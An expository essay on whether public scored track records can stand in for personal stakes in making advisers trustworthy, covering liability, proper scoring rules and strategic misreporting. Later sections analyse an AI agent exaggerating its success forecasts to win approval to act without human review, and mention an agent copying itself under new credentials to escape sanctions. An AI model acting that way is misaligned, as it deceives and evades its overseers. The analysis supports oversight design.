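# Can scored track records replace personal stakes in making advice trustworthy?

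## What would a public record have to do to replace an adviser's stake?

An adviser is a person, organisation or AI system whose forecast or recommendation someone else acts on. The person acting usually knows less about the matter than the adviser, and so needs a reason to believe the advice. Often that reason is the adviser's stake, which means the adviser loses something if the advice turns out badly, for example by paying damages, losing a fee or bearing part of the loss. A scored track record offers a different reason. It is a complete, dated log of an adviser's forecasts or cases, graded by a fixed rule once the outcomes are known.

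Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* recounts how a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay $812.02 to a customer named Moffatt, who had relied on wrong information about a bereavement fare from the chatbot on the airline's website. Suppose, by contrast, that a weather forecaster publishes a chance of rain every evening, and a public table lists all her past forecasts beside the next day's weather. If she gave a 20% chance and rain ruined a wedding, the couple would have no claim on her. They may still have better grounds for believing her next forecast than Moffatt has for believing the chatbot.

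Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that bad advice causes, is also narrower than the Air Canada order suggests. The law firm Lerners, writing on the same case, says the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. Under that test, an adviser who took reasonable care but was still wrong owes nothing, whereas the forecaster's table counts all her misses, including those she made despite taking care and those that hurt nobody.

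### The four jobs of a stake

A stake gives the adviser a reason to be honest and careful, drives out bad advisers, gives the listener some evidence of the advice's quality, and compensates the person harmed. People tend to call all of these "accountability", but a record could plausibly do some of them and not others.

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) makes the most forceful case for stakes as an incentive. It starts from Hammurabi's code, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than the owner or any inspector, and can most easily cut corners there. Taleb and Sandis argue that only his own exposure to the harm removes that temptation. They conclude that nothing can replace such exposure where the risks are hard to see and the person taking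 them keeps the gains while someone else bears the losses.

They also count lost reputation as exposure, if a mistake lowers future earnings. By that definition, a public record that clients read and act on is itself a mild stake. The useful distinction is therefore between a penalty that law or contract fixes beforehand and a loss of business that follows only if people read the record and go elsewhere. A record can create the second, so in principle it can replace a stake as an incentive.

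Taleb and Sandis also worry that an adviser whom clients judge solely on past performance, and who shares in gains but not in losses, does best by choosing risks that rarely show. A method that fails disastrously once in a hundred years has about a nine-in-ten chance of getting through a decade without a disaster. They recommend ignoring forecasters' opinions and asking to see their portfolios instead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring political experts, and his co-authors later challenged Taleb to be equally open about how his own hedging strategies had performed. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply from Taleb's side that defended the view that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong tool for extreme events, answered that trading records can hide rare risks and do not work like goals in a football match. This objection is a good one for pandemics and financial crashes,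 but it has much less force for rain, where the forecaster's mistakes come to light within a day.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter compared the effects of liability and reputation in a laboratory experiment, described in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2009). The 936 participants traded in a market for what economists call credence goods, such as car repairs, where the buyer may never learn whether he needed what he got. The seller found out whether the buyer needed a major or a minor treatment, then chose which one to provide and what price to charge. The experimenters ran sixteen versions of the market, switching four features on and off, including liability and reputation. Liability had a large effect on how well the market worked, and reputation had very little.

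That result is weaker evidence against records than it looks, because the experiment compared perfect liability with private memory. Under "liability" the rules prevented a seller from providing too little treatment, which no court can do. Under "reputation" each buyer could recognise a seller and remember his own dealings with her, but he learned nothing about anyone else's. Dulleck and colleagues also report earlier work by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods whose quality buyers could judge after purchase. There, reputation did improve what sellers provided, and it made no difference whether buyers saw only their own history or every seller's. Together, the two experiments tentatively suggest that making a record public helps less than one would hope, and that much depends on whether the buyer can tell a good result from a bad one.

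A personal stake can drive out bad advisers as well as encourage good behaviour, and driving them out works even on people who cannot improve. Taleb and Sandis compare the dangerous driver, whose own crashes eventually take him off the road, with the unskilled forecaster who bets his own money and goes bankrupt. A public record does not bankrupt bad advisers, so clients or employers have to remove them, and the American market for financial advice suggests that they do it badly. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) report in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that 7% of US financial advisers have a record of misconduct and roughly a third of those are repeat offenders. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but according to the working-paper version, 44% of those dismissed were back in the industry within a year.

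These disciplinary records are public, but PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* notes that unsophisticated retail investors do not know they exist. A list of complaints is far from a scored track record, and the figures also count against stakes, because losing a job is a stake and rehiring partly undid the loss. Still, a record that investors do not read filters out very few bad advisers. Tetlock raised a related doubt about pundits in an article for Project Syndicate. Optimists expect competition to weed out commentators with poor records, while sceptics suspect that the media reward those who flatter popular prejudice, in which case the famous ones could be the less accurate ones.

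Records do best at the third job, informing the listener, because they show directly how often the advice has failed. A stake informs the listener only indirectly. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic economic account of how stakes inform, describes how guarantees assure buyers by moving the risk of poor quality to the seller, and how a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. A buyer can infer from a guarantee that the seller expects to make money after paying the claims, but not how often the product fails, and a rich seller can afford many failures.

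A record cannot do the fourth job, which is to compensate the person who followed bad advice. How much this matters depends on who else would pay. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that insurance and public programmes already cover many of the losses for which people sue manufacturers, and that getting one dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They say the same method would apply to physicians and accountants, though the conclusions might differ. Their thesis is disputed even for products. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) wrote a full response, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, in the same journal volume.

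Polinsky and Shavell concede that market pressure protects customers, who can leave, but not strangers, such as the fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes. Public records of advice have the same limit. If a dam's owner follows a bad engineer's advice, the people living downstream may be harmed without ever having had the chance to look the engineer up.

### What counts as a scored track record

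Most advisers can produce some kind of record, even if it is only a page of testimonials. A record can do three jobs, but to do any of them it has to meet five requirements. Each requirement prevents one way an adviser could appear better than they are.

The adviser must log and date each forecast before the outcome, because people falsely remember having known what would happen. The log must also define beforehand what will count as the outcome. A forecast of "more than fifty deaths in political violence by 31 March, by the count of a named source" can be graded with little dispute, unlike "unrest is likely to grow". Finally, the log must include every forecast, since a tipster who calls twenty matches and deletes the ten he got wrong has a perfect log. Science has the same problem. Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that unsuccessful studies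 are hard to publish, so a summary of the published ones often makes an effect look much larger than it is.

The scoring rule also has to be fixed in advance, or the adviser can pick whichever measure makes the results look best. The record must cover enough cases to make luck an unlikely explanation. About one guesser in a thousand will call ten coin tosses in a row correctly, so among several thousand guessers a few will look gifted.

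Records that meet all five can still differ in what they grade. A meteorologist has a forecast record. She states a probability, the weather does what it would have done anyway, and the grade compares the two. A surgeon's mortality rate is an outcome record, which grades the results of what the surgeon did. Those results also depend on how ill the patients were to begin with, so a surgeon who takes the hardest cases can have worse figures than a less skilful colleague, and whoever compiles the record has to correct for that somehow. The forecaster has an easier time here, since she cannot improve her score by turning away difficult clouds. (She could still pick easy questions, if someone let her.)

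Most advice combines forecasts with value judgements. "Have the operation" contains a forecast of what will happen with surgery, another of what will happen without it, and a judgement about which result the patient should prefer. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on how to pay advisers for what they report, points out that a report can mix conditional predictions, causal claims, proposed actions and evidence whose worth depends on the client's goals, so accurate probabilities are not enough to make it faithful. The client may also reject the recommendation, and then the outcome reflects the client's choice rather than the adviser's. A forecast record therefore covers only part of what an adviser does, while an outcome record covers more but is also affected by things the adviser did not control.

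### Can a layperson read the record?

All of this assumes that people without the adviser's knowledge can tell whether the adviser was right, and they may not be able to. If only an expert can judge an answer in astronomy, for example, then only an expert can count how many past answers were correct, and a layperson still has to take an expert's word for the record.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric when laypeople cannot check it and exoteric when they can, and he observes that the same statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. If a person keeps making claims that nobody else can check at the time, and they keep turning out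 right once everyone can, laypeople may infer that she has some special knowledge or method, even if they have no idea what it is.

The argument covers repairs and treatments as well as predictions. A car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can see that the car now runs. Goldman responds to the suspicion that such successes are luck by pointing out that many of these problems have a vast number of possible solutions. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from. A few successes on problems like these can be stronger evidence of expertise than a long run of correct yes-or-no calls. Once laypeople have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for.

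Goldman says a layperson can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts who disagree in front of him, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up the witnesses. The judge may be no better informed. Judges usually admit experts on credentials or experience, but Garrett and Mitchell argue that both are often poor proxies for proficiency and that many expert witnesses have no evidence of how well they perform. In principle, someone could compile the missing records.

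Levy's deeper objection is that in the disputes where people most need help, the two sides also disagree about what counts as success. Even at the garage, new brake pads that work are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Economists and epidemiologists still argue over whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Researchers also disagree about how the 2008 recession affected mortality. Some estimate more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in OECD countries, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If experts cannot agree on the outcomes, laypeople have little hope of using them to judge advisers. Levy adds that where a record is clear, it has usually ended the argument already.

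A scored track record can meet part of this. If two camps define the outcome beforehand, they can't quarrel afterwards about which figure was supposed to matter, and Levy's examples are mostly disputes in which nobody did so. But defining the outcome doesn't establish how many people would have died without the lockdown, or how long the old brake pads would have lasted. Levy's last remark is less damaging than it sounds, because most advice never becomes a famous controversy. People choose between mechanics and tax advisers every day, and a clear record could still help them, though nobody has compiled one yet. I think Goldman's argument holds for claims whose outcomes people can see, but fails for claims about what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

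### Why AI makes the question pressing

An AI system cannot pay damages, because it owns nothing. For now the law holds the company behind it liable. Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court rejected Google's defence that users know AI can err and can check the sources. The European Union's revised product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), they expose manufacturers, importers and digital platforms to a greater risk of no-fault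 claims.

So the company has a stake, but it may never have seen the particular answer. Some legal scholars have considered granting AI systems legal personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that injured people could then be left suing defendants without assets while the companies that profit escape liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses requiring AI agents to hold registered capital or insurance, which would at least put money behind the advice. It also notes that an agent facing a sanction might copy itself and continue under new credentials, which a human adviser cannot do. The agent could escape a bad record just as easily, unless someone ties the record to the underlying system or its maker.

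Users also often cannot follow how an AI system reached its answer. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable if those affected can ask it for information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun argues that much of today's AI allows none of the three. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) adds that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. A client who can neither question the adviser nor spot the error is in the position of Goldman's layperson. That client can use Goldman's method without understanding the adviser's reasoning, as long as the client can later see whether the answers were right.

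There is some evidence that people judge advisers by results. In an experiment with human advisers who had AI support, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that the adviser's performance affected trust more than the form of the support did. But participants gave the credit and blame to the human, and even when the AI visibly caught and corrected mistakes, their trust in it did not increase. They watched only one scenario, which is a poor substitute for a log of several thousand graded cases. An AI system can build up such a log far faster than any surgeon.

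## How does a scoring rule reward an honest probability?

The weather forecaster's public table needs a formula that grades each forecast against the next day's weather. A bad formula can make her forecasts worse. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will grade well than to work out the weather, so they write down something other than what they expect. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a formula under which a forecaster who states her forecasts as probabilities gains nothing by doing it.

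### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The Brier score, in the version most people now use, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry.

Suppose an adviser believes the probability is q but says p. By her own reckoning she will pay (1−p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1−q. Her expected penalty is therefore

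q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q(1−q) + (p−q)².

An adviser who believes an event has probability q but states p has an expected penalty of q(1−q) + (p−q)². The first term comes from her uncertainty, so it applies even if she is honest, and nothing she says can change it. The second comes from stating something other than what she believes, and it is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 70% and says 90%, her expected penalty is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 if she says 70%. Saying 50% would also add 0.04, so she gains nothing by being too cautious either.

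A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome matters because using the plain gap as the penalty would reward exaggeration. The adviser who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as her stated probability p rises. Her expected penalty would be 0.42 if she said 70%, 0.34 if she said 90%, and 0.30 if she said 100%. Anyone who thought an event slightly more likely than not would do best to call it certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a similar fault in a linear score for quantities such as temperature, which encourages forecasters to put too much probability on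 the values they think most likely.

Many informal records just count correct calls, as in "right eight times out of ten". Gneiting and Raftery classify this scoring method as proper but not strictly proper. An adviser can't improve her count by lying about which outcome is more likely, but she gets the same credit for saying 51% as for saying 99%, so she has no reason to be exact.

### The logarithmic score and the general form

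The other common rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to whatever happened. Reversing the sign makes it a penalty, which for a forecast of 90% is 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it doesn't. The adviser who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.61 if she says so and 0.76 if she says 90%. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens is infinite, while the Brier penalty for a single forecast is never more than 1.

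Both rules come from one construction. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to work by McCarthy in 1956. The mathematician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous and more general form. It starts from a curve G that gives an honest adviser's expected score for each belief she might hold, with higher now meaning better. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1−q), a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. Any curve that bends upwards all the way along (a strictly convex function) will do. To score a report of p, draw the tangent to the curve at p and read off its height at 1 if the event happened, or at 0 if it did not:

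S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1−p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that picturing tangents to a convex curve may be the best way to think about proper scoring rules, and the picture shows why they reward honesty. An adviser who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score equal to the height, at q, of the tangent drawn at p. A convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the highest tangent at q is the one that touches the curve there. She therefore gets her highest expected score by reporting q.

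Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve, apart from some technical exceptions. There are infinitely many of these rules and all reward honest probabilities, so whoever keeps the record must choose between them on other grounds.

### Calibration and discrimination

An adviser can be perfectly honest and know almost nothing. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every evening is perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for any other probability the forecaster uses. Her Brier score is 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. A better forecaster sorts the days into a large group with a 10% chance of rain and a small group with a 90% chance. If it rains at those rates in each group, her Brier score is 0.09.

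What she adds is discrimination, the ability to separate cases that happen from cases that do not. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that this ability appears separately:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short way to calculate the parts, which is to replace each probability the forecaster stated with the frequency at which the event followed it and then score the forecasts again. The improvement in score is her calibration error. Her discrimination is the amount by which these corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast of the long-run average. The constant forecast's score, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on how often it rains.

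| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sorts days correctly into 10% and 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Sorts days the same way but says 0% and 100% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row still easily beats the cautious one at the top, and her clients can correct for her overconfidence. As Zhu and Ebert note, statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle, but it can't improve discrimination. It wouldn't help the clients of someone who says 30% every day. Brier published a real series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, though still far more often than after their low forecasts. A client who had seen those figures could have read "80% or more"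 as "about even" and still found the forecasts useful, as long as the forecasters' habits stayed the same.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score, not just Brier's, splits in this way, and that a better-informed forecaster does better on the discrimination part.

### Scoring against a baseline

Base-rate uncertainty comes from the questions, not the adviser, so a raw score can make someone with easy questions look more skilled than they are. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who says 2% every evening scores about 0.02, far better than the skilled forecaster's 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations.

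The usual remedy is to compare the adviser's score with that of a baseline, a simple reference forecast she must beat to have added anything. With the Brier score, her "skill" is 1 minus her score divided by the baseline's. The forecaster who sorts days into 10% and 90% has a skill of 57%, while the desert forecaster has a skill of zero. Negative skill means clients would have been better off with the baseline.

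Brier's own example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. His figures are twice the modern ones because he added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain. Brier noted that the 30% baseline is slightly unfair to the forecaster, since nobody knew beforehand how often it would rain. Someone relying on past climate might have said 20% each time and scored 0.44.

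Siegert worries that the long-run average is often too easy to beat. He tested forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983–2009 using a version of Brier's score for quantities, measured in degrees. The forecasts scored 0.138, better than the long-run average's 0.22. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, which cut the forecasts' advantage by about half. Similarly, a financial adviser who beats "shares rise in most years" may have added very little. Where people trade on the outcome, the market price is usually harder to beat.

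Dividing by the baseline's score also slightly weakens the incentive to be honest. That score varies with the outcomes too, so an adviser can sometimes improve her expected ratio by shading her forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's finding that, for the Brier score, the gain from shading becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. With a short record, subtracting the adviser's score from the baseline's is safer. She can't influence the baseline, so honest forecasts still give her the best expected result.

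### What a score pays for effort

Reporting a belief honestly takes an adviser no extra work, but forming a good one may take weeks. If she starts at 50% and research will move her to either 80% or 20%, it lowers her expected Brier penalty by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. Research that would move her only to 60% or 40% lowers it by only 0.01. The reduction grows with the square of how far the research moves her, so research that moves her only slightly does very little to lower her penalty.

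Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The fee is 100 minus 100 times the squared gap between forecast and outcome. An analyst who knows nothing says 50% and receives 75 for certain. If research would move her forecast to 75% or 25%, it would raise her expected fee to 81.25. If the research costs more than 6.25, she does better to skip it and honestly report 50%.

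A different proper rule can pay the analyst more for the same work. If the investor pays 100 when the analyst's probability is on the correct side of 50%, and nothing otherwise, the research raises her expected fee from 50 to 75. That gain is four times as large as under the previous rule, with the same maximum payment. But the analyst receives the same fee whether she says 60%, 75% or 90%, so the investor gets more research but a less exact answer. Liu and Saona cite work by Li and colleagues showing that rules of this kind, with the dividing line at the adviser's starting belief, give the strongest incentive to investigate when payments have a ceiling and the adviser doesn't mind risk.

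### Rare harms

The Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about very small probabilities. If an engineer says that a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year when the true figure is 1%, her extra expected penalty is 0.009², or about 0.00008. Over 10,000 such forecasts, about a hundred dams would fail where she had led people to expect ten, but her expected total penalty would rise by only about 0.8, which is less than the penalty of 1 for saying 0% once about something that then happened.

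Under the log score, the same understatement carries a penalty of about 0.014 per forecast. The two rules use different units, so we can compare each figure with the penalty for saying 90% instead of 70%. The Brier score penalizes that ordinary exaggeration about 500 times as heavily as the engineer's tenfold error, while the log score penalizes it about 11 times as heavily.

Proper scoring rules differ because they represent different people's decisions. Wu (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI* that proper scores can measure what a forecast is worth to a rational person who acts on it. People act at different probability thresholds. Someone might carry an umbrella at a 40% chance of rain but leave a valley at a 0.5% chance that the dam will break. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes how each proper rule averages over such thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally,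 so only 1% of its weight falls on thresholds below 1%. The log score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

For dams and dangerous drugs, the log score is therefore the better choice, though a single forecast of 0% can ruin an otherwise excellent record. The record keeper can prevent this by rejecting forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. The choice of rule can also change which forecaster ranks higher. In one comparison in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the Brier and log scores ranked two forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders.

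### What happens when the score is worth money

These derivations all assume that the adviser wants a good score. A score affects what she does only if her pay depends on it, if clients or employers use it to choose advisers, or, for an AI system, if developers train on it. Even then, other rewards may give her a reason to report a probability she doesn't believe. Pay is the most direct of the three incentives, but it creates its own difficulty.

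A proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest average payment, but a risk-averse analyst may prefer a lower, more certain one. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. If she says so, she receives 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If she says 50%, she receives 75 whatever happens. If she dislikes risk enough, she will take the certain 75 and hide what she knows. Less extreme risk aversion still tends to pull reports towards 50%, so the investor hears a forecast less confident than the analyst's real belief.

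One response is to correct the reports afterwards for attitudes to risk, using a method that Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues developed in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*. Another is to let the score determine the adviser's chance of winning the larger of two rewards. Sandroni and Shmaya describe a scheme in which a better Brier score raises that chance, and *The Binarized Scoring Rule* proposes a similar method. With only two possible payments, an adviser who wants the best chance of the larger one should tell the truth, however much she dislikes risk.

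Ordinary cash payments can't do the same. Liu and Saona prove that, except for reports of complete certainty, if a cash rule is proper for every degree of risk aversion, the report either has no effect on the payment or affects it only through which outcome the adviser called more likely, which amounts to counting correct calls again.

The lottery scheme works less well in practice than in theory. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance of winning $8. To answer honestly, the students only had to repeat the number. When the screen showed how each answer would affect their chances of winning, 41.5% of the answers were false, and where the right answer was not 50%, the false ones tended to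 be shifted towards 50%. When the experimenters left out those figures and said only that honesty gave the best chance of winning, false answers fell to 21.7%.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain this, since the more risk-averse students were no more likely to misreport. Some students wrote afterwards that they had noticed an answer of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but about a third of the answers were still false.

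Danz and colleagues cite other experiments in which rules designed to reward honesty did better than both other rules and no payment at all. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that such rules did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

A public record can't hide its scoring formula, as the most successful treatment in Pittsburgh did, because outsiders need the formula to check the grades. As in the students' lottery, a small misreport also barely lowers the expected score. The loss is (p−q)², where p is the probability a person believes and q is the one she reports. A student who believed 80% and said 70% cut her chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. An adviser paid this way would need only a slight reason to move her forecast by ten percentage points.

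## Why might a scored adviser still misreport?

Under a proper scoring rule, an adviser who cares only about her score does best by reporting honestly. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves this for a family of scores meant partly for overseeing AI systems. Its analysis leaves out advisers with any other incentive, which most advisers have.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about the coming weekend. If rain looks likely enough, the mayor will hold a civic ceremony in a rented banquet hall instead of the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. Reporting 40% adds 0.01 (0.1²) to her expected Brier penalty. If the booking is worth more to her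 than that, she will report 40%, and the misreport will be hard to detect in a public table of her forecasts.

Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster by a proper score and subtracting whatever she gains from the decision. If the booking is worth 0.05 to her, the mayor deducts 0.05 whenever he rents the hall. The choice of venue then doesn't affect her payoff, so only her score influences what she says. Boutilier proves that any payment rule making honesty optimal for such an adviser has this form.

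The deduction may deter her from forecasting, so the mayor may have to pay her extra to take part. In the worst case, the extra is as large as the difference in value to her between her best and worst outcomes. He also has to know what the booking is worth to her. If he knows each of her interests to within a margin δ, she can still gain up to 2δ by misreporting. The harm to him is limited, because she gains most from lying close to his threshold, where he has little preference between venues. Keeping the threshold secret weakens her incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Boutilier advises asking people whose interests in the decision are small or match one's own.

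### When the decision-maker can only say yes or no

Often nobody can deduct anything. For example, an AI agent asking for permission to act without human review has no money, and its developers may have fixed its training rewards long before. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) therefore removes the deduction from Boutilier's problem. In this version, the decision-maker inherits a scoring rule and can choose only which forecasts to accept.

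The adviser wants to carry out some action and states the probability that it will succeed. A proper score rewards her accuracy, and she also gains a prize if the decision-maker approves the action. The prize is the value to her of permission to go ahead, measured in the units of the score. The decision-maker wants to approve only actions that are likely enough to succeed. If he gains 2 from a success, loses 3 from a failure and neither gains nor loses from refusing, he breaks even when the probability of success is 60%.

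Small exaggerations barely affect an adviser's score. Overstating a probability by two percentage points adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, so if a slightly higher forecast slightly raises the chance of approval, an adviser who wants approval gains from exaggerating a little. This incentive disappears only if approval doesn't depend on the forecast at all, but then the decision-maker can't use the forecast to tell good proposals from bad ones.

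He could try to keep the distortion simple by making the chance of approval rise linearly with the forecast. Suppose he approves a forecast of 50% half the time, one of 90% nine times in ten, and so on, and the prize is 0.04. Nearly every adviser will then add exactly two percentage points to her real belief. He can subtract them to recover that belief, but his approval now depends partly on chance. Someone who believes her plan has a 30% chance of success gets permission 32% of the time, and someone who believes hers has a 90% chance is refused 8% of the time.

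The decision-maker wants to approve everything above 60% and nothing below. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule achieves this, and that his best rule always gives some advisers a reason to misreport. They call this "endogeneity" in their title because the decision-maker himself causes the false reports by using the forecasts as well as he can.

### Raising the bar

Suppose the decision-maker approves any plan with a forecast of 60% or more. Moving a forecast from p to r raises the adviser's expected penalty by (r − p)², so if approval is worth 0.04 to her on the same scale, she will exaggerate by up to 20 points. Every adviser who believes a plan has more than a 40% chance of success will report at least 60%, and the decision-maker will approve many plans he should refuse.

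He can predict the exaggeration, so he can allow for it by setting the bar at the highest report that an adviser who believes exactly 60% would be willing to give. On the Brier score, solving (bar − 0.6)² = 0.04 gives a bar of 80%.

| Adviser's belief | Extra penalty for saying 80% | What she says | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0900 | 50% | Refuse |
| 59% | 0.0441 | 59% | Refuse |
| 60% | 0.0400 | 60% or 80% | Either |
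| 65% | 0.0225 | 80% | Approve |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 80% | Approve |
| 90% | Not needed | 90% | Approve |

The decision-maker now approves exactly the plans he would have approved if he knew what the advisers really believed. He doesn't need to know how many good and bad plans there are, but he does need to know the scale of the score. Brier's original version gives scores twice as large, so a prize of 0.04 would put the bar at about 74%. With the log score, the same prize would put it at about 73%.

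In this example, the chance of approval can also rise in a straight line from zero at 70% to certainty at 80%, instead of jumping suddenly at 80%, and everyone is still sorted correctly. If it rises more slowly, he starts to make mistakes, but Lovén and Tarkoma find that the loss is very small when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

With the Brier score, no such bar exists if the prize is too large. An adviser who believes 60% expects to lose at most (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 by exaggerating, which happens when she claims certainty. If approval is worth more than 0.16 to her, she will claim whatever the rule requires, and so will some advisers who believe less than 60%. To screen them out, the decision-maker can approve only forecasts of 100%, and only some of the time. With a prize of 0.25, approving 64% of these forecasts lowers the expected prize to 0.16 and returns the dividing line to 60%,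 but he also turns away 36% of the good plans. The log score avoids this problem because a false claim of certainty carries an infinite penalty.

How well the bar works depends on how accurately he estimates the prize. If approval is really worth 0.09, advisers will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points, and a bar of 80% will let through any plan whose adviser believes it has more than a 50% chance of success. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that an overseer would have to estimate this figure from how the AI system was trained, and that their model covers a single decision. The model also assumes that the adviser is scored whether or not the plan goes ahead, although people rarely learn how a rejected plan would have turned out.

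The misreporting also makes a public record less informative. Everyone who believes between 60% and 80% says 80%, so if their beliefs are spread evenly, forecasts of 80% will come true about 70% of the time. This is harmless if the decision-maker only wants to sort the plans and nobody else uses the number. Lovén and Tarkoma give examples where somebody else does, such as a clinician who reads a triage score or an insurer who turns a forecast into a premium. Readers of a track record also use the number. They can learn to read "80%" as "about 70%", but they can't tell advisers who believed 61% from those who believed 79%.

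Boutilier's deduction therefore suits a public record better when the adviser can pay. Lovén and Tarkoma show that charging her exactly the value of the prize on approval restores honest forecasts. The charge doesn't improve the approval decisions, which the raised bar already gets right, so a decision-maker who cares only about those has little reason to impose it. Lovén and Tarkoma see the same conflict in credit rating agencies and auditors.

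### Competing for first place

An adviser with no interest in the decision may still want to beat other advisers. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. Only the one with the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the forecaster who says 80% wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, so her chance of the prize rises from 20% to 80%, while her expected Brier penalty rises by 0.0225.

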